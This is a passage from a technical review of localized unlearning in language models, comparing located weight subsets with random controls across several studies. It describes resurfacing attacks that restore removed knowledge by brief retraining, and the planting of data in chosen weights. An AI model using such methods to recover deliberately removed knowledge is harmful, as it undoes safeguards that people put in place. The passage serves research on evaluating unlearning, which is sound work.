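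On the training prompts, all the subsets did about equally well. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup MLPs did better than every other subset, including random MLPs, in all four tasks. Their lead was small when the edit changed a whole sport to golf and large on CounterFact. In the main comparison on individual athletes, the model chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often with the lookup MLPs than with Causal Tracing or full training. The choice of layers therefore seems to affect whether an edit carries over to a new format.

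The size of this advantage is uncertain, partly because Guo and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for the random MLPs. They report that the best rate depends strongly on the subset, but they searched for it only for the lookup MLPs, Causal Tracing and the whole model, and reused the lookup MLPs' rate for the random ones. That rate cannot have been far too low, since the random MLPs learned the edits on the training prompts, but a different one might have helped the edits generalize.

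The other weakness is that random sets of whole MLPs vary a great deal in how much they overlap with the located set. The lookup subset for athletes in Gemma-7B consists of six of the model's 28 MLPs. A random draw of six has about a 20 per cent chance of including none of them and a 9 per cent chance of including at least three. Guo and colleagues do not state how many random sets they drew.

When Guo and colleagues tested relearning, edits to the lookup MLPs were at most a little more resistant than edits to randomly chosen parts of the model. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. The model recovered up to 63 per cent of the removed answers after edits located by Causal Tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup MLPs. This headline gap is between two localizers, and Causal Tracing was an unusually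 bad one. In the full comparison, the lookup MLPs were still the most resistant, but Guo and colleagues describe random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive".

That test was also informative on only one of the tasks. When all the athletes in one sport had been changed to golf, every model recovered fully, unsurprisingly, since the answer for one basketball player reveals the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 per cent. Resistance to relearning therefore gives little reason to prefer the lookup MLPs to random ones.

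Guo and colleagues also looked for the original sport inside the edited models. They trained probes on athletes whose sport they had not changed and applied them to the athletes whose sport they had changed. In Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, the probes detected less of the original answer in the early layers after edits to the lookup MLPs than after any other edit. In Gemma-2-9B, editing random MLPs was again competitive.

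Part of the early-layer advantage follows from the order of a transformer's layers. Signals pass from earlier layers to later ones, so changing an MLP in layer 20 can't affect a probe's results at layer 8. A subset drawn mostly from later layers can therefore do little to change the early signals. A set of other components from the same early layers would be a better control, because it could change those signals too.

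### Resetting weights in image classifiers

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2025) reports another positive result, for image classifiers. Its method, Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient on the forget set, which is the SNIP score. DEL selects whole channels, where a channel is the set of weights that produce one output of a layer, and scores each channel by averaging its highest weight scores.

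DEL also differs from the other methods here because it resets the selected weights, erasing whatever they stored, and then trains them on the retain set. The forget set was a tenth of the training images. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared each result with a model retrained from scratch without those images. A good method should match the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set and on new test images. It should also match the retrained model's score under a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data.

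They first varied the unit and the score separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures are distances from the retrained model in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Unit | Score | Forget accuracy | Attack score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | Gradient size | 7.6 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| Single weights | Weight times gradient | 15.1 | 16.3 | 11.6 |
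| Channels | Gradient size | 12.3 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Channels | Weight times gradient | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

Changing only the unit or only the score made forgetting worse, while changing both made it much better. A localizer's score can therefore work well with one kind of unit and badly with another. This matters for any study that moves a localizer from single weights to larger units.

The main alternative to DEL is SalLoc, which selects the single weights with the largest gradients on the forget set and so serves as a gradient control. With a budget of 30 per cent for both, DEL came closer to the retrained model on all three measures on CIFAR-10. For forget accuracy, the distance was 0.4 points for DEL and 2.8 for SalLoc. Each localizer used the unlearning method that suited it best, so the difference may be partly due to the unlearning methods. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs,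 both used resetting. The distances were 0.8 points for DEL and 1.4 for SalLoc, with standard deviations of about 1.5 and 2, so the difference could easily be chance.

Other controls trained only the layers nearest the input or only those nearest the output. Resetting the layers nearest the input removed the forget set quite well but reduced accuracy on new images. Resetting those nearest the output preserved test accuracy but removed too little at small budgets.

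Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also compared each localizer with a layer-matched random control that used the same unit of selection. They conclude that localized unlearning succeeds because of which weights it selects, not merely how many. This test is stricter than a comparison with random MLPs because it rules out an advantage from the choice of layers. At a budget of 30 per cent, the random mask should also contain at least 30 per cent of the located weights on average, which makes a difference harder to detect.

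The result may depend on the reset. Resetting destroys everything the subset stored, including information used for the retained data, so training then has to repair the damage from a bad choice of subset. Training with the usual losses for language models starts with all the weights intact and adjusts them gradually, so a random subset may be much less of a handicap.

### Random value vectors against three localizers

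Lee and colleagues present the most direct challenge to localized unlearning in language models. They trained LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to remove a tenth of it with the NPO loss. Each unlearning run updated only 10 per cent of the value vectors, which are the rows of each MLP's second matrix. They selected these vectors with one of three localizers (Activations, MemFlex or WAGLE) or, as a control, at random, and averaged the random results over three draws.

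Lee and colleagues wanted to compare the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, because a single finished model may simply have forgotten more and lost more. Their first measure, AUES (area under the extraction strength curve), begins with how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word:

`extraction strength = 1 - (length of the part shown) / (length of the answer)`

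If the model can complete a 20-token answer after seeing the first five tokens, or word pieces, the extraction strength is 0.75. Forgetting is one minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retention is the average on the retain set.

To get a curve from one unlearning run, they mix the weights of the original and unlearned models:

`theta_mixed = (1 - a) * theta_original + a * theta_unlearned`

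They raise a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and plot retention against forgetting for each mixture. AUES is the area under this curve, and a higher value means the model retains more as it forgets.

The second measure, MU95, fixes the amount of damage. TOFU's model utility score measures the abilities a model should keep. Lee and colleagues find the mixture at which utility drops to 95 per cent of its original value and record the forget quality there. Forget quality measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forget set resembles that of a model never trained on that set. The scale is logarithmic, and values closer to zero are better.

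| Value vectors trained | LLaMA3.1-8B, AUES | LLaMA3.1-8B, MU95 | OLMo2-7B, AUES | OLMo2-7B, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | -14.87 | 0.582 | -14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | -16.84 | 0.542 | -14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | -15.97 | 0.508 | -16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | -16.61 | 0.517 | -15.17 |

Random vectors had the best score in every column. On the OLMo model, the AUES gaps were 0.04 to 0.07, far larger than the standard deviation of 0.001 between random draws. On the LLaMA model, WAGLE tied with random vectors on AUES, since it was only 0.004 behind and the standard deviation was 0.005. WAGLE did clearly worse on MU95 on the same model, by 1.7 against a standard deviation of 0.33.

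The located vectors did differ from random ones in the learning rate they needed. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate for each method until the model had forgotten nearly everything without collapsing. Random vectors needed a rate of 0.00006, while Activations and WAGLE needed only 0.00001. The located vectors apparently had more influence on the forget set per step. They still gave no better trade-off, perhaps because they also influence the answers that the model should keep.

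The random vectors came from anywhere in the model, so the experiment does not show why they did better. The localizers may have ranked the vectors badly within each layer or concentrated on unsuitable layers. A layer-matched control would distinguish these explanations.

### Did the adaptation weaken WAGLE and MemFlex?

One could object that neither WAGLE nor MemFlex was built to select value vectors. The CIFAR-10 results show how much a change of unit can alter a localizer's performance. Lee and colleagues ran three further comparisons between WAGLE and random selection on the LLaMA model, each changing a single part of the experiment.

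| Change from the main experiment | WAGLE, AUES | Random, AUES | WAGLE, MU95 | Random, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors | 0.526 | 0.521 | -16.82 | -14.34 |
| RMU loss | 0.498 | 0.493 | -19.15 | -18.95 |
| Single weights, 80% budget | 0.532 | 0.536 | -13.54 | -11.40 |

RMU is a different kind of unlearning loss that pushes the model's activations on the forget set in a random direction. In the first two rows, WAGLE led on AUES by 0.005, which is between one and two standard deviations of the random draws. It was behind on MU95 in all three rows, though under RMU its deficit was smaller than one standard deviation.

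Only the last row addresses the objection, because it is the only one where WAGLE ranks single weights as its developers intended. The two subsets share most of their weights at this budget, but random selection was still ahead by 2.1 on MU95, and the standard deviation between random draws was 0.02. Freezing the 20% of weights that WAGLE ranked lowest seems to have been worse than freezing a random 20%.

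The reply is therefore much weaker for WAGLE, at least on this model and data set. It still applies to MemFlex, which Lee and colleagues did not test with its original modules.

### Ten selection methods on the same budget

Qian and colleagues compared a larger group of methods on Natural-TOFU, a data set derived from TOFU. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the NPO and SimNPO losses, and subsets of about six million weights. Like Lee and colleagues, they used the value vector as the unit.

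Their own method begins with the Intervention Score, which takes the predicted forgetting, subtracts the worst predicted damage, and divides by the effect on neutral text. For one value vector, the predicted effect on a loss q is

`effect_q = - sum over j in the vector of (g_qj * u_j)`

where g_qj is the slope of loss q for weight j, and the first unlearning step moves weight j by a small multiple of -u_j. Suppose one vector has a predicted forgetting effect of 0.8 and causes damage of 0.5, while another has a forgetting effect of 0.4 and causes no damage. If both affect neutral text by 0.1, their scores are about 3 and 4. The second vector ranks higher, although the first has twice the effect on the target knowledge.

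After 160 of 200 training steps, the full method tries replacing 1 per cent of the selected vectors and trains for another 20 steps. If the result looks promising, it runs the rest of training with several different replacements and keeps the best result. The table shows how far each alternative fell short of the full method on a score of forgetting minus damage, so a negative figure means the alternative did better.

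| Selection method | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| FILA's relative Fisher score | 0.003 | -0.001 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Activation patching in the MLPs | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Storage score | 0.033 | 0.162 |
| Activation-Down | 0.040 | 0.149 |
| Activation | 0.041 | 0.155 |
| MemFlex | 0.095 | 0.210 |
| Projected Causal | 0.111 | 0.132 |
| WAGLE | 0.136 | 0.298 |

Random selection beat seven of the nine other alternatives under both losses. Only GRAIL, which uses gradients, and the relative Fisher score, which compares a weight's importance for the forget and retain sets, came closer to the full method. WAGLE was last with both losses. The methods differ by up to 0.3, so the budget was small enough for a bad choice to matter. This makes the strong result for random vectors more informative than it would be at a large budget.

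Qian and colleagues call these margins descriptive because each is the sum of two differences from separate sets of runs, not a direct comparison. The first difference is the Intervention Score's lead over random selection with a fixed subset, which was only 0.003 under NPO and 0.002 under SimNPO. The second is the gain from reconsidering the subset later.

The later revision added 0.002 and 0.005. It chooses between continuations by the same final score that Qian and colleagues report, and it can always keep the original subset, so it cannot lower the score when it runs to completion. The random subsets were not revised in this way. Under SimNPO, this step accounts for nearly three quarters of the full method's lead over random selection, and random subsets might have gained as much from it.

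The ranking of the alternatives is more reliable than the full method's lead over them, because the revision increases that lead by the same amount for every alternative under a given loss. The ranking agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that random vectors do better than those selected by WAGLE or MemFlex. But Qian and colleagues also had to apply these localizers to value vectors, so the objection about units applies here too.

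### Why do the results differ?

Differences between the tests explain part of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues found almost no difference between subsets on the training prompts, and the advantage of the lookup MLPs appeared when they changed the question format. Extraction strength uses the original question, so it may miss such an advantage. Qian and colleagues also leave stronger attacks on the unlearned model to future work. The negative studies therefore don't contradict the multiple-choice results. Relearning tests explain less of the disagreement, because random MLPs resisted relearning nearly as well as the lookup MLPs did.

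The unit of selection may matter just as much. A random tenth of all value vectors includes roughly a tenth of those in every MLP, so it always contains some of the weights that look up facts, whereas a random set of whole MLPs may contain none. Both findings could be correct if unlearning requires training the early MLPs but not any particular vectors within them. One could test this by training random value vectors from the lookup MLPs and, separately, an equal number from other MLPs, then asking multiple-choice questions.

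The studies also differ in how the model acquired the knowledge. During pretraining, models learn from many documents which sport a famous athlete plays. Lee and colleagues taught their models about the invented authors in a short fine-tuning run that could change every weight, so there may be no compact storage site for a localizer to find. Even for knowledge from pretraining, located subsets are not always clearly better than random ones. When Chen and colleagues removed biological knowledge, the circuit's lead over random components was small enough to be due to chance.

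The best evidence that the data matter comes from a second benchmark in the study by Qian and colleagues, for which experimenters had trained the knowledge into known weights. The unit was again the value vector, and the losses again included NPO and SimNPO, but random selection ranked ninth of the ten methods under NPO and last under SimNPO.

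## Does it help to update exactly the weights where knowledge was stored?

If updating random weights works as well as updating the located ones, the reason may only be that the localizer chose the wrong weights. Checking the localizer against a second attribution method doesn't show whether it chose correctly. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measures only whether the two methods agree.

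Experimenters can plant facts in a chosen set of weights, called an oracle subset, so they know where the facts are stored. They can then unlearn the facts in exactly those weights and compare the result with unlearning elsewhere. If unlearning in the oracle subset works clearly better, location is useful and existing localizers are not good enough. If the two work equally well, finding the storage site more accurately would not help, at least with that loss.

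### Unlearning in the planted value vectors

Lee and colleagues made this comparison with the same two models and the same invented authors as in their test of existing localizers. It has three steps:

1. They fine-tune the whole model on the retain set only. The resulting model is the ideal outcome of unlearning, because it has never seen the forget set.
2. They pick a random 10 per cent of all value vectors and train the forget set into those, with everything else frozen.
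3. They pick another random 10 per cent from the remaining vectors. Starting from the planted model, they unlearn the forget set once in the planted vectors and once in the other ones.

The control is unusually well matched. Both subsets are random draws of the same type of unit, so they are spread across layers in nearly the same way, and they have no weights in common. The planted vectors should have an advantage, because the planted model differs from the ideal one only in those vectors, and restoring their earlier values would be a perfect solution. Changing only the other vectors generally can't achieve this.

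Besides NPO and RMU, Lee and colleagues used two other losses. WGA makes the old answers less likely, especially the words the model is most sure of, and DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know". The table gives averages over five seeds for AUES, the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and MU95, the forget quality at a fixed loss of utility. Higher is better for both.

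| Model and loss | AUES, random | AUES, planted | MU95, random | MU95, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | -10.33 | -10.00 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | -9.45 | -8.56 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | -13.26 | -13.60 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | -13.75 | -13.64 |
| OLMo2-7B, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | -13.88 | -13.77 |
| OLMo2-7B, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | -14.19 | -14.33 |
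| OLMo2-7B, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | -13.62 | -13.52 |
| OLMo2-7B, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | -12.95 | -13.62 |

The planted vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the random ones in seven. Averaged over the eight rows, the planted vectors were 0.0003 worse on AUES and 0.05 better on MU95. The p-values for the differences were between 0.31 and 0.72. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with NPO on invented personal records, such as phone numbers. AUES was 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for the random ones, and the difference was again not significant.

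### How strong is the tie?

A p-value above 0.3 does not prove that two subsets are equally good, and these p-values are less informative than usual. For AUES, Lee and colleagues randomly swap points between the two curves and count how often the shuffled curves differ as much as the real ones. But all the points on a curve come from mixing the same two models, so they are not independent, and the shuffling ignores the variation between seeds. The test for MU95 has the same weakness. Neither test shows whether planting the facts in different vectors would give the same result.

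The spread between seeds is a better guide. For NPO on the OLMo model, it gives a rough 95 per cent interval of -0.02 to +0.02 for the planted vectors' advantage in AUES. It is therefore unlikely that their advantage is as large as the 0.04 to 0.07 by which random vectors beat the existing localizers on that model. MU95 is much noisier, with an interval of about -1.5 to +3.3 for NPO on the LLaMA model, so a sizeable advantage is possible there. The best evidence against a sizeable advantage is that the differences have no consistent direction across the eight rows.

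The losses might also keep training from using the advantage. They depend only on the model's final output, and many different changes to the planted vectors can satisfy them, so training may never find the perfect solution. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained each MLP's output to match that of the ideal model, which gives much more direct guidance. On the LLaMA model, updating the random vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as updating the planted ones.

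Changing weights outside the set where a fact was planted can cancel the fact's signal on one prompt but not on another. Suppose, as an invented example, that planting a fact added 0.5 to one entry of value vector A. On the training prompt, A has a coefficient of 2, so the planted fact adds 1.0 to that entry of the MLP's output. Vector B is outside the planted set and has a coefficient of 1 on the same prompt, so subtracting 1.0 from the same entry of B cancels the planted signal exactly. If a reworded prompt gives A a coefficient of 2 and B a coefficient of 0, the signal returns in full.

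With thousands of vectors to adjust, training can cancel the signal on many prompts at once and keep the side effects small. But the planted weights still contain the fact, and a score based on the original questions can't show whether training removed the fact or only cancelled its signal. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their unlearned models to see whether the facts came back.

### Resurfacing as a measure of removal

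A resurfacing attack tests for this difference by briefly retraining the unlearned model and checking whether the removed knowledge returns. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on models that had unlearned some of the invented authors, retraining each model for one epoch on the retain set, the forget set, or both. The table gives the extraction strength for a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model, where a lower value means the model can reproduce less of the forgotten answers.

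| Model | Before retraining | After retain set | After forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |

Before retraining, RMU seems to have removed the knowledge completely, since the RMU model scores lower than the model that never saw the authors. After retraining on both sets, the RMU model can reproduce most of the answers. The same retraining hardly improved the model that never saw the authors, so RMU must have left much of the knowledge in the weights. Without that baseline, we could not tell whether the RMU model had recovered the answers or learned them during retraining.

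*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a likely mechanism using real facts about celebrities. They measured each neuron's influence on the old answer by multiplying its activation by the slope of the answer's probability. After unlearning, most of the positive influence remained, while negative influence grew. The neurons that carried the fact apparently still worked, but others now suppressed it, much as vector B cancels vector A in the example.

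The location of a change can affect how long it lasts. In a weight matrix, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is

`gradient_ij = (slope of the loss at output i) * x_j`

where x_j is the input's activation. If x_j is close to zero on the retain set, retraining on that set barely moves the weight, so an unlearning change made there survives. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues turned this into a score for how far an unlearning update concentrates on weights that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of -0.78 with the amount of knowledge recovered, compared with -0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved.

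Much of that correlation may come from the difference between methods that delete selected weights, which had high scores, and methods that adjust weights throughout the model, which all scored close to zero. The study also lacks the most useful control, deleting an equal number of random weights. It does include a magnitude control, but deleting the largest 3 per cent of the MLP weights reduced the model's utility to zero.

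Low recovery after retraining doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge was erased. In another test, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of a Qwen model. Retraining then restored nothing because the noise had removed almost no knowledge. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) warns that a model may also resist relearning because it has become worse at learning anything. A resurfacing test therefore needs to show that the model had forgotten the data before retraining and can still learn something new.

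### Personal data planted in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues combined planted knowledge with a resurfacing attack. Their benchmark, LACUNA, plants invented personal data in individual weights of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia had earlier built a benchmark that planted text in whole neurons, but they did not use it to test unlearning.

Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the model's last two layers. They then continued pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text, which could change every weight, and text about these people, which could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. When each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the eligible weights,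 the model could not memorize the data reliably.

Three of the groups supply the forget set, so the planted location covers 15 per cent of the eligible weights. The unlearning method OracleGrad takes a mask of these weights and trains only them, using gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues compared OracleGrad with SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a model-editing method that changes MLP matrices in a few chosen layers.

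They measure localization with an AUC, the probability that a random weight inside the planted mask has a higher change score than a random weight outside it. A value of 0.5 means the method doesn't favour the planted weights. The next table gives results for email addresses, with the smaller model first in each pair. Memorization is the percentage of words or word pieces in the answers that the model predicts correctly, and MMLU is the change in the model's general-knowledge score.

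| Method | Forget set memorized | Retain set memorized | MMLU | Localization AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100 | -1.5 / -1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100 / 100 | -1.8 / -28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100 / 100 | -1.2 / -1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

OracleGrad could only change weights inside the mask, so its high AUC is expected. On the larger model, MemFlex had the same memorization and MMLU scores as OracleGrad, although its changes did not favour the planted weights. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that good output scores don't require changing the weights where the knowledge is stored. However, MemFlex's average probability for the retained answers fell almost to zero, while OracleGrad's stayed at 99.9 per cent.

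Boglioni and colleagues ran the resurfacing attack by retraining the last two layers on questions about other people whose data the model had memorized. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had their data leaked at least once. On email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. On phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad. The evidence that OracleGrad is more durable than the best ordinary method therefore comes mainly from email addresses.

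### The missing random mask

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But they ran gradient difference only on the planted mask, not on a random mask of the same size or on all the weights. OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in whether they target the planted weights, but also in the loss, the number of weights they train and the layers they can change. They also balance forgetting and retention differently. On the smaller model, OracleGrad gave the retain loss a fifth as much weight as the forget loss, while SimNPO gave it a three-hundredth as much.

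The choice of loss probably doesn't explain OracleGrad's advantage. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used gradient difference without a mask, the model recovered more than it did after NPO, a close relative of SimNPO. Yang and colleagues found the same with a Llama model. When they retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts, it answered 48 per cent of the others correctly if they had used gradient difference for unlearning, and 18 per cent if they had used NPO. The models and data differ, but the results suggest that the mask helped OracleGrad.

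Updating exactly those weights may have helped for reasons unrelated to storage. The sparsity claim could explain why OracleGrad preserved MMLU performance so much better than SimNPO on the larger model, because a mask that covers 15 per cent of the eligible weights limits damage to the rest of the model. The mask also excludes the last two layers, which are the only layers the attack retrains. If SimNPO suppressed some of the data by changing those layers, the attack could undo the suppression directly. A random mask drawn from the same eligible weights would have both advantages without targeting the weights that stored the planted data.

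Qian and colleagues later compared ways of selecting value vectors on the 7-billion-weight model, and random vectors came ninth of ten under NPO and last under SimNPO. These rankings don't show that location matters, because no method could have found the storage site by choosing value vectors. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights at random, so every value vector contains about the same share of them. The better methods may have found vectors where the planted weights had changed most, or vectors with more influence on the answers. The random vectors may also have needed a higher learning rate, since Qian and colleagues kept the optimizer the same for every subset.

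The rankings also changed with the loss. Projected Causal ranked first under NPO and eighth under SimNPO, while FILA's relative Fisher score rose from eighth to second. The planted location was the same in both cases, so location alone cannot determine which vectors are best to train. Qian and colleagues also tested gradient difference on this model but report no random subset for it, so that comparison lacks the control too.

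### A storage site that predicts the better intervention half the time

Qian and colleagues also planted 36 facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, storing each one either in a LoRA correction or in the model's own weights (the backbone). A storage score distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.981. They then used NPO to unlearn each fact once through LoRA and once through the backbone, with about six million trainable parameters each time. LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts, and the better route matched the storage site for only 17.

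Qian and colleagues present the 17 matches as evidence that accurate localization does not identify the better intervention. The number is less informative than it seems. They don't state how many facts they stored in each place, but the experiment has 18 pairs, and both AUC values they report fit an even split. With 18 facts in each place and one win for the backbone, the results must be:

| Where the fact was stored | LoRA did better | Backbone did better |
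|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 17 | 1 |
| Backbone | 18 | 0 |

The storage site matches the better route in the 17 cases at the top left and in none at the bottom right. The only other possible total was 19 matches, had the backbone's one win been for a fact stored in the backbone. Because the facts are split evenly between the two storage sites and LoRA is almost always the better route, agreement would be close to one half however much or little the storage site matters.

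LoRA did better for all 18 facts stored in the backbone, so the experiment refutes the rule that one should always intervene where the knowledge is stored. The storage site could still have affected the size of LoRA's lead. Comparing the average lead for the two groups of facts would test this, but Qian and colleagues do not report those averages. They do report a correlation of -0.23 between the storage score and LoRA's lead, which is compatible with no relationship given that there were only 36 facts.

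LoRA also differs from updating selected backbone weights in that its six million parameters can alter whole matrices, while six million backbone weights are only a small part of the model. LoRA may therefore have performed better because it suits this task better, in which case we learn little from the result about how to choose among the model's own weights.

### Does planted storage resemble natural storage?

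In all three experiments, the researchers decided which weights could store the facts. During ordinary training, every weight can change, and a fact may end up spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to models trained this way. They chose a budget of 10 per cent partly because it let the model learn the forget set about as well as training all the weights would.

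Confining knowledge to a few weights can make it easier to remove, even with a method that doesn't use its location. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia, reserving one attention head and 64 MLP units in each layer for biology. The models differed in the share of training steps, from none to all, during which biology articles could change only these reserved parts. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods that didn't use the location of the reserved parts. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separate biology knowledge suffered about a quarter of the collateral damage under two methods and about three quarters under the third.

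If planted facts are unusually separate from everything else, unlearning them may do little damage whichever weights are updated. That would leave less for good localization to improve, and could make a tie between planted and random weights more likely. With natural knowledge, choosing the right weights might matter more, or there might be no compact set of right weights to find. Planted and natural knowledge may also differ in how they resurface after unlearning. The theory of relearning in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers knowledge acquired in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, because its assumptions about how training changes the model do not hold for pretraining.

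### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Lee and colleagues compared planted weights with a matched control but measured only outputs. Boglioni and colleagues measured whether removed knowledge resurfaced, but without a matched control, so the two results are compatible. Changing the planted weights might be unnecessary for good outputs but necessary for lasting removal. It is equally possible that any sparse mask outside the last two layers would have resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did.

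The easiest way to find out would be to run resurfacing attacks on models unlearned with Lee and colleagues' method, since that experiment already has both subsets. A fuller test would use the LACUNA models. Their six planted masks cover 30 per cent of the eligible weights, which leaves room for four separate random masks of the same size as the forget mask, with the same share of each matrix. One would run both gradient difference and SimNPO on the planted mask, on each random mask and on all the eligible weights.

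Each run would need its own learning rate, and all runs should stop at the same level of forgetting. Retraining only the last two layers would show whether information about the forgotten data still reaches them, and retraining the whole model would be a stronger attack. A model that never saw the forget set would provide the baseline, and training on a set of new people would show whether the unlearned models can still learn.

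If the random masks resist the attacks as well as the planted one, OracleGrad's durability comes from sparsity or from the layers it doesn't update. If they match it on output scores but leak more after retraining, storage location matters for removal in a way that output scores don't capture. If the planted mask clearly does better on both measures, the tie that Lee and colleagues found may depend on their unit of selection or how they planted facts. Repeating the test on models with different degrees of separation, like those Wybitul and colleagues trained, would show whether any advantage persists as storage becomes more like an ordinary model's.

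## Do located weights stand out when they are edited, zeroed or copied directly?

Training a subset of weights tests what it can learn, while zeroing the weights or copying them into another model tests what their current values do. A localizer can therefore beat random selection in one kind of test and only match it in the other.

The model from the earlier example has 100 weights, all starting at zero, and outputs their sum. Fine-tuning raises the output from 0 to 1 by increasing ten weights by 0.1 each. A localizer finds those ten. A random control of ten weights includes one of them on average. The table gives the model's output after three interventions.

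| Ten weights | Zeroed in the fine-tuned model | Copied into the original model | Trained in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, on average | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The two subsets do equally well in training because any ten weights can move by 0.1 each. They differ when zeroed or copied because the ten random weights hold only a tenth of what fine-tuning stored. Conversely, a weight close to zero with a large gradient learns quickly, but zeroing it changes almost nothing.

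Editing, zeroing or copying weights directly can support claims that they are necessary, sufficient or unique. Weights are necessary for a behaviour if it disappears when they lose their present values. They are sufficient if changing them alone produces the behaviour, and unique if no other subset of the same size would produce it. Suppose a model refuses a request when at least one of two neurons is active, and harmful requests activate both. If either neuron alone is zeroed, the model still refuses harmful requests, so neither is necessary. Copying either neuron into a model that never refuses would make it refuse, so each is sufficient and neither is unique.

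Comparing the located weights with a matched control adds evidence of specificity, because zeroing enough weights anywhere would remove any behaviour. Uniqueness is much harder to establish, because a single other subset that works would refute it, and one might exist even if every random subset tested has failed.

### Zeroing neurons to delete memorized text

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of localizers on two benchmarks. In the injection benchmark, Chang and colleagues trained new information into a small set of weights and checked whether each localizer found them. They used four models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. A random 1 per cent of the neurons contains on average 1 per cent of the injected ones, which provides a simple baseline. The benchmark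 tests whether a localizer finds where information is stored, not whether it finds the best place to intervene.

The deletion benchmark uses text that a model memorized during pretraining, so nobody knows where the model stores it. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons a localizer selected and measured how much of the text the model lost, to test whether those neurons were necessary for recalling it. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which reused their code, describes the procedure as ranking the neurons within each layer and switching off the same proportion of every layer. A random selection with the same proportions therefore matches the localizer's selection in the number of neurons per layer.

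*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that localizers adapted from pruning did well in these tests. One of them, Hard Concrete, learns by gradient descent which neurons to switch off. But removing the located neurons often damaged the model's memory of other texts too. Boglioni and colleagues likewise note that attribution methods select largely the same neurons for different memorized texts.

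A random control would not show whether the located neurons are specific to one memorized text. Random neurons may matter little for any memorized text, so a localizer could beat them by finding neurons that support memorization in general. A better control is the set of neurons that the same localizer selects for a different text.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* addresses the side effects with BalancedSubnet, a method that locates and removes memorized information. It outperformed other methods at removing this information while preserving performance on the target tasks. This supports BalancedSubnet as an intervention, but does not by itself show that the selected weights store only the memorized text.

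### Zeroing the rows a model needs least

A localizer should also be able to find weights that a model can do without. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested this on five models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They zeroed whole rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one number in the matrix's output. They did not retrain the models afterwards, so the remaining weights could not adjust to compensate.

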